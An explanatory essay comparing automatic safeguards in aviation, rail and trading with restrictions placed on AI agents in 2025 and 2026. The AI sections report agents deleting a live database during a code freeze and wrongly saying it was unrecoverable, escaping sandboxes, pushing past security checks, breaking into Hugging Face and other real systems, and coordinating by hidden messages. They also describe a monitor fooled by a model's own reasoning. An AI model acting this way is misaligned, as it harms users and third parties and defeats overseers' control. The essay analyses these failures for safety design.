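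The BFU also found that the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. This is a weak argument for disconnecting TCAS, which exists for the occasions when a controller notices a conflict too late or not at all. This controller noticed 43 seconds before the collision, after missing the conflict for several minutes. If another call from the Airbus had kept him busy for half a minute longer, only TCAS could have separated the aircraft.

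Giving the controller priority would not have been enough either. He had spoken only to the Tupolev's crew, so the Boeing's crew would have followed their advisory and descended under either rule. He would have needed to instruct both crews, but his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he had about three new pictures between the advisories and the collision. The BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction in that time even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending.

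### The rule that pilots follow TCAS

The rules in force that night contradicted each other. In training objectives issued in 1997, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had advised pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. But ICAO's main operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The crew's decision was consistent with the Tupolev's flight manual, which described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

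In October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU asked ICAO to settle the matter. ICAO's council adopted a requirement for airline manuals the following March, effective from 27 November 2003. Under ICAO's revised procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or proximity to the ground take precedence. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path.

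The pilots still fly the aircraft, but they have lost most of their freedom to disregard TCAS instructions. This resembles the aided steering on *Los Angeles*, where planesmen followed a moving light. TCAS manoeuvres are rare and last only seconds, though, so following them is unlikely to erode pilots' ordinary flying skill.

According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, TCAS takes priority over a controller's instructions because the controller's radar is slower and less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly. The advice also warns pilots against relying on their eyes, because they may have spotted the wrong aircraft.

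The aviation journalist Learmount described a near miss with the same cause as Überlingen. A controller told a Boeing 767 crew to climb immediately, and just afterwards their collision-avoidance system advised them to descend. They obeyed the controller while an Airbus A319 was climbing as its own system had advised. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

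The rule left a weakness in the software uncorrected. TCAS could reverse its advisories if one crew manoeuvred against them, but only under conditions that included at least 100 feet of separation in the new direction. The two aircraft at Überlingen never met those conditions. Engineers had already developed a modification that, according to Eurocontrol's simulation, would have triggered a reversal and kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had followed it. ICAO cites simulations in which a newer system, ACAS Xa, makes near collisions about 20 per cent less likely and reduces unnecessary alerts. Regulators thus kept automating this task, although the BFU also wanted at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times.

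### Chatsworth and automatic braking

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the commuter train's driver had been sending text messages while on duty. He had enough time to stop for the signal, but he apparently never noticed it. By the time the crews could see each other's trains around a curve, neither could prevent the collision.

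The next month, Congress required positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. A computer on board compares the train's position and speed with the signals and speed limits ahead and calculates where braking must begin. It warns the driver first and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. A person still drives the train, and PTC acts as the protection system.

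Railways had until the end of 2015 to finish installing positive train control (PTC), but Congress later extended the deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration announced on 29 December 2020 that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles that required it. Before then, passenger trains took curves too fast and derailed in New York in 2013, Philadelphia in 2015 and DuPont, Washington, in 2017, killing fifteen people in total. A working PTC system should have prevented all three accidents.

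Those derailments are better evidence for PTC than the record since 2020. The accidents it can prevent were already rare, so several years without a major one would be weak evidence that it works. PTC also cannot prevent accidents caused by a broken rail or a car stuck on a level crossing. Automatic braking was technically sound, but in 2010 the railroad regulator estimated that over twenty years PTC would cost roughly twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth.

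### Five seconds in the flash crash

In mid-afternoon on 6 May 2010, American share prices, which were already falling, dropped about another 5 per cent within minutes. They regained most of that in about twenty minutes.

The regulators' joint inquiry focused on one large sale of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its selling to a share of the volume traded in the previous minute and ignored the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Like a heater with a bad sensor, it was responding correctly to a misleading measurement. (Some researchers think the inquiry blamed this seller too much, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.)

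An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The pause had let buyers enter orders while no further sales could push the price down. Individual shares had no comparable pause, and some later traded for as little as a cent. Exchanges afterwards cancelled the most extreme trades.

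### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

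Knight's router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

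In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The update replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which had no working check for when to stop.

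The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold short.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault earlier. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

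The technology team then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code to process orders there too. The team had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While they tried to diagnose the fault, the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

### What an automatic limit would have done

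The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, Knight would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second and a firm-wide limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds. The true rate varied, but a working limit would have stopped the orders long before anyone found the missing code.

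Such an authority limit works regardless of what has gone wrong, because it acts on the size of the firm's exposure. A kill switch, which cuts a firm's connection to the market, is closer to a protection system, though many versions need a person to trigger them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but had not fitted one to the router.

The SEC had already adopted the rule requiring these controls in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, and its main requirements applied before the end of 2011. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that error but did not ask whether another system could send bad orders for a different reason. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called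 its first enforcement action under the rule.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a comparable limit for AI. In their scenario, a developer raises the cap on customers' hourly requests, and people misuse the model to run destructive agents. The company acts only after journalists uncover the misuse, restoring the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. This would limit the damage without cutting off an emergency service, but in a failure as fast as Knight's, the cap would have to take effect automatically.

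### Limits under later stress

In 2013 American exchanges began using price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies the band was 5 per cent either way. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. A separate circuit breaker stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day.

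On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The pauses prevented worse prices in individual securities, but they also made funds harder to value when trading in their components had stopped.

The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices fell further after some of the halts, but this is only weak evidence against the breaker, because a pause can give buyers time to respond to a technical fault but can't remove a real reason for prices to fall. The breaker did not operate on 4 April 2025, when new American tariffs sent the S&P 500 down about 6 per cent. Investors could keep trading through a severe fall, as the designers had intended, but the day did not test the halt.

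Automatic limits can also fail. In June 2024 a software fault in the service that publishes the price bands halted trading in dozens of stocks, and screens showed one class of Berkshire Hathaway shares down by more than 99 per cent. The unnecessary halts were disruptive but cost far less than Knight's failure to stop trading.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss pop-up warnings without reading them all, but automatic hard limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest reached a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup's businesses for weak controls, including the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

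### Why the machine could have the last word

In aviation, trading and rail, people were the weaker safeguard against failures this fast. The Zurich controller had outdated radar data and did not know about the TCAS advisories, and Knight's engineers could not diagnose their software as fast as it traded. The train driver at Chatsworth had time to react but was not paying attention, and a computer that monitors every signal corrects for such inattention.

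The choice was easier on the railway and in the market because trains and orders can be stopped safely. A braked train may cause delays, and a blocked order may lose a customer money, but neither is likely to cause a disaster. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so TCAS needed a coordinated manoeuvre, which required a rule that bound both crews.

An added safeguard also needs reliable information. Washington's Metro returned to manual driving because its system lacked reliable information near Fort Totten, so that decision is not evidence against positive train control (PTC). At Knight Capital, another part of the order system had recorded that the 212 customer orders were filled, but nothing passed this information to the router.

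## AI agents restricted by their developers and users in 2025 and 2026

Knight Capital's router could only send orders, so it could do only one kind of damage. An AI agent may be able to edit programs, delete files, run commands and use the internet, so its owner can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. In 2025 and 2026, companies that built or used agents restricted them after several failures. Some restrictions took a working agent away from its users, while others interrupted a model's training or held back its release, which delayed the developer but left users with their existing tools.

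### A deleted database and a cloud outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit that writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. By his account on X, he had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change without his permission, but the agent deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

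A command like that can finish in seconds, so Lemkin had little chance of stopping it. His freeze was only an instruction typed to the agent and, like Knight's $2 million limit, was not connected to anything that could block an action. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Replit kept the agent in service but limited what it could access.

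Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and that it had deleted and rebuilt the environment in which a service ran. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have. It also said that the interruption had affected one tool in one region, and that someone working by hand could have caused it too. Afterwards Amazon required a second engineer to review access to live systems.

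In March the newspaper reported that, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon denied this as well. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that an engineer had followed the tool's bad advice in that case, and that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents.

Amazon sells Kiro and has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but their accounts of the December outage are compatible. Broad permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Whether the permissions or the agent was at fault, a second reviewer could catch the mistake if they understand the change and don't simply approve the recommendation on the screen, as some Patriot crews did.

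### An agent suspended inside OpenAI

OpenAI suspended an unreleased agent that its own staff were using. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's public rules told participants to post on an outside website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then followed the public rules. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another test, the model kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a security check blocked it.

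OpenAI quickly took the public post down, but others had already copied the method it described, and several later record-holders in the same contest credited it. Nobody could reverse the leak, though it did no obvious harm.

The existing controls had checked one action at a time. OpenAI explains that each step in a long session can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that reviews the entire session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI also built tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

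Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the remaining ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on that machine, which failed because it timed out. The low rating may be fair, since the command could affect only one machine, but it partly reflects the luck of the timeout. OpenAI did not say how long the suspension lasted. By 20 July 2026, the model had been back in use for several weeks without a serious breach of the safeguards.

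### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that encouraging report on the same day its investigators connected its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A different model was mainly responsible. It was working on cybersecurity evaluations, for which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the model could do.

The agents were supposed to find weaknesses in test software without using the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May. An internal team noticed some of this later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about it. Staff rebuilt the damaged service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they were running commands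 on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, after the agents had also gained control of part of the company's research network.

The harm therefore began about three days after the agents regained internet access, but OpenAI took eleven days to notice. A person watching the agents would have had plenty of time to stop them. In early July, OpenAI had returned a system to use after fixing only the part that had visibly gone wrong, as Washington's Metro had in 2005.

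OpenAI stopped the evaluations, blocked access to the model responsible and imposed several pauses, mostly on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it put in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of its most capable models where they could run code or reach the internet | Limited use returned "fairly quickly", the rest one workload at a time | Stronger isolation for each workload |
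| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Tested and strengthened research environments, with wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown, and no live internet access |

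The last pause followed the separate breach in September. Even the August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold.

The second cause of the August slowdown was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so in its case OpenAI was acting to prevent a failure it feared. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

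Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default matters because the Zurich controller and Knight's engineers both lost time trying to work out what was happening while the danger grew. However, monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

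OpenAI later replayed the July activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Those 30 hours would easily allow an hour for detection and diagnosis. But the investigators had used lessons from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay gives little evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of failure.

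The company also tested Astra before release, in simulations based on the July evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra in September, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

### The September breach

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This is better evidence for the new monitoring than the July replay, because nobody had prepared the system for this particular breach. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, which makes it closer to a near miss than an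 accident.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. To decide whether it could restart, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, in some cases reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still gave them some connection. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

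OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the conditions for a restart, whereas Washington's Metro needed its regulator's approval to bring back automatic driving. In a trial review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

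OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. Models now practise on a large stored collection of web pages, so that nothing they do can affect an outside website. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted whether physically separating data centres from the internet would be worth requiring researchers to work at data centres around the world. OpenAI's restriction is less drastic and fits the fault well, since both breaches required a path to the internet. But it depends on the same kind of software barrier that OpenAI's agents had just broken through.

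During the pause, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that the same rigour is harder to achieve in AI, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. A developer may not know what abilities the next model will have until it has been trained, whereas a reactor's designers can analyse beforehand what will happen if a part fails.

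In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier Astra remained available, so no customer lost an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company set no public date or numerical test for the release.

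### Anthropic's halted evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its Claude agents had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It later counted four incidents involving seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's environment was connected by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

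Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that an incident in April had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Customers could use Claude throughout.

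Anthropic built detectors to spot escape attempts in its own evaluations and training. In evaluations, the detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It works much more like a protection system than OpenAI's alerts do, because it stops the agent without waiting for a person to decide.

Outside testers could resume once they agreed to new conditions. Before each evaluation, they must first have the model itself look for ways out of the environment under close supervision, then confirm that the environment is sealed. They must tell the model what is out of bounds and use a monitor that stops any run that breaks the rules. They must also make sure the task can be solved, because agents often look for a way around an impossible one.

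OpenAI's figures support that last condition. Before the Hugging Face attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 per cent). According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have prevented much of the trouble, although customers will sometimes give agents impossible tasks too.

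By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its evaluations and most of its training. Some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better detector was available. Human review was not always reliable. During an overhaul in the spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty, but reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

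In October the company extended its restrictions after a broader search found less serious incidents outside the cybersecurity exercises, including one in which an agent sent an invented tip to a police website. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut back live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. In tests, its blocking tools had stopped all the reported cases, but the company evidently did not consider that enough proof.

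### More agents in the same companies

Both companies were using agents more while they imposed these restrictions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is uncertain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI had made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

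OpenAI ran more experiments per active researcher in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. More computing power had also become available, so agents may not account for all of the increase. The record came in the same month that OpenAI announced its training pause.

The companies mainly restricted where agents could act and continued to rely on them for research and programming. The restrictions are more likely to last because they interfere less with work that people value, but this reliance also makes a full withdrawal harder each month. Anthropic's engineers presumably still know how to write code, but they could hardly replace four-fifths of the company's output at short notice. They could also lose their skill, as the planesmen on *Los Angeles* did while standing at the controls.

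### Many copies of one model

The comparison with older automatic control works best for common-cause failure. A developer can run thousands of agents from one model, and a dangerous tendency in that model is likely to be in all of them. METR's independent investigation of the July attack found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also shared their discoveries, so an opening found by one became available to the rest, whereas the faulty track circuits in Washington could not spread their failures to each other.

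The volume of AI models' work makes human supervision difficult. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access, and the first automatic scan selected 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic had Claude review these, a job that would take one person about 80 working years at a minute per record.

Automatic monitors can fail together with the agents they watch. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the ones that block actions as they happen caught it, but another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. A monitor that relies on the agent's own description of events lacks part of the separation that nuclear designers require between control and protection.

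Speed is a weaker similarity. The deletion of Lemkin's database was as sudden as a jam dive, but the break-ins took hours or days, and people failed to intervene because they did not look. Better monitoring could therefore help more with AI agents than with a submarine half a minute from crush depth. Monitoring can't do much about a destructive command, which has to be blocked before it runs.

### Open-ended tasks and possible intent

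A submarine's steering computer is set to hold a depth, so the crew can see how far off it is. No single measurement shows how well an agent is repairing a program or solving a research problem. An agent's authority is also harder to limit. A stop can hold the stern planes to ten degrees, but an agent can do something dangerous through many steps that are each permitted. Developers can still restrict an agent's access to live data and the internet, which is why many of the 2025 and 2026 restrictions took that form.

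A seized ram doesn't look for another way to push the boat down when the crew correct it. An agent that meets an obstacle may try something else, and this changes the arithmetic of safety barriers. Suppose a barrier stops 999 attempts in every 1,000. Against one attempt it is excellent. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

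Agents that learn from earlier attempts, or from each other, could do better than that.

Whether this persistence amounts to intent is disputed. OpenAI's long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security check. During the July attack, an agent wrote that the intrusion was arguably unauthorised, and the attack continued. Anthropic found that the agents in its own cases had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, but it found no coordination, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. One Anthropic model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points in the record.

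Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it had already withdrawn an earlier conclusion that relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. METR had agreed to investigate independently. The dispute over intent matters less for designing a barrier than for monitoring. An agent that tries many routes to finish a harmless task can find the same gap as one that means harm, but an agent that wanted to conceal its actions could also write misleading reasoning.

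Engineers have also not agreed on a safe state for agents. A developer can stop a training run and store the model with some delay, much as a railway can brake a train, but an agent stopped halfway through changing a company's database may leave the database unusable. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing, but in software that other companies have built on the model, the task stops. Some effects also remain after an agent stops. Ending the Mythos 5 run would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that had already installed it.

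## Why a rare fast failure can outweigh a good average

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training runs and cut their agents off from the internet, they gave up useful work to avoid a kind of harm that had been rare. Navies, railways and regulators have made the same trade-off with much simpler machines. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how the benefits lost compare with the harm avoided, and that comparison favours automatic control more often than its critics might expect.

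### Expected loss

Expected loss is the size of each kind of loss multiplied by how often it happens, added up over a year. Take an imaginary plant. Under manual control it has 100 minor losses a year, each of size 1, and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe of size 10,000:

manual: 100 + 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 110.

Under automatic control it has only 10 minor losses, and some yearly chance p of the same catastrophe:

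automatic: 10 + 10,000 × p.

The two totals are equal when p is 1 in 100. Below that, automatic control does better on average, even though a catastrophe may be several times as likely as it was under manual control. If p is 1 in 500, for example, automation doubles the risk of catastrophe but still cuts the expected loss from 110 to 30. A critic therefore has to show more than that the machine could fail horribly, because people can too, and automation prevents 90 minor losses a year.

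The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe:

break-even p = manual chance of catastrophe + (minor losses saved ÷ size of catastrophe).

| Size of catastrophe | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 530 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 920 |

As the catastrophe gets bigger, the minor losses matter less, and automatic control has to come closer to the 1-in-1,000 record of the people it replaces, though on this measure it never has to beat that record.

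### How speed removes rescue

The single number p hides two different questions, which are how often the controller fails and how often somebody catches the failure. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate them:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of the harm.

Speed acts mainly on the middle term. Suppose the plant's controller fails dangerously once in 20 years:

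| How many failures operators stop in time | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 15 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 60 |
| None, because the failure is too fast | 1 in 20 | 510 |

The controller is the same in every row, but it is much better than manual control (110) if its failures are slow and nearly five times worse if they are too fast for anyone to stop. A forecaster who overestimates how often people will stop a failure can therefore reach the wrong conclusion, as the FAA may have done by assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a false MCAS activation.

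Fast failures also make it harder to learn how often the controller fails. If failures were slow, operators would see about 99 near misses for every catastrophe, and after a few decades they would have a fair idea of the failure rate, but when failures are fast, the first one anybody sees is a catastrophe.

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital and get a 98 per cent chance of failure for each software deployment. This figure is weak evidence because they divided the actual loss by an assumed maximum loss and an assumed level of automation, which treats the loss from one disastrous morning as an average. They argue more convincingly that a firm can reduce its expected loss by preventing faults or by stopping them sooner, and that where nearly every fault currently causes harm, money spent on stopping them sooner reduces the loss more.

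### What a clean record can show

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5 per cent, solve for p, and the answer is close to

3 ÷ n.

After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure, p, is about 3/n. To show that p is below 1 in 100 a year, the plant's owners would need about 300 failure-free system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year). If the catastrophe were ten times as large, they would need almost 1,600. By the same rule, the *Los Angeles* steering computer's 185 days of operation were too few to rule out a dangerous failure every 62 days.

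The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5 per cent of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because to claim that, an assessor would also have to state what they believed before the test.

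Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs should, after any period without a failure, give even odds that the system will last as long again. By the same formula, the chance of a catastrophe in the year after 100 failure-free years is about 1 in 101. An owner who cares only about expected loss would therefore still have a long wait before switching to automatic control, roughly 100 system-years, and one who wants 95 per cent confidence would wait for 300.

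Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

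The number of aircraft justifies such a strict target. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that if a system fails catastrophically once per billion hours on average, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a 1,000-aircraft fleet. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

### Shortcuts around the testing problem

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six small programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Each improvement takes longer than the one before because testers find the frequent bugs first.

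After a repair, the earlier years without failure are also weaker evidence of reliability, because they were recorded on the old version and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the repaired software for a long time, which brings the tester back to the original problem.

A good development process helps, but less than its practitioners tend to hope. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, if a method has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, an observer with no earlier beliefs should give the next attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining 1 in 12 chance is a large doubt to have about a system that must almost never fail.

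In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a reply to their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that its basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but assessors then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that judged the results were right. They also complained that others had credited them with a universal numerical limit on what testing could prove. They had proposed none, because a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

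Zhao and colleagues offer a more hopeful answer. Their method lets an assessor state a partial belief and then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. If the plant's owners have good reason to be 90 per cent sure that p is no higher than 1 in 1,000, perhaps because a simple, well-checked protection system stands behind the controller, they need about 83 clean system-years, instead of 300, to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 100. If they begin only 50 per cent sure, they need about 325. Most of the assurance has to come from the design, and the clean years add to it.

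A clean record can mislead if the tests resemble each other. In some scenarios in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a system that never failed earned less confidence than one that had failed a few times. A long run of successes may mean only that the tests kept repeating an easy case. If the records are incomplete and an assessor doesn't know which kinds of failure occurred, the assessor has to assume the least favourable possibility to keep the estimate conservative, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

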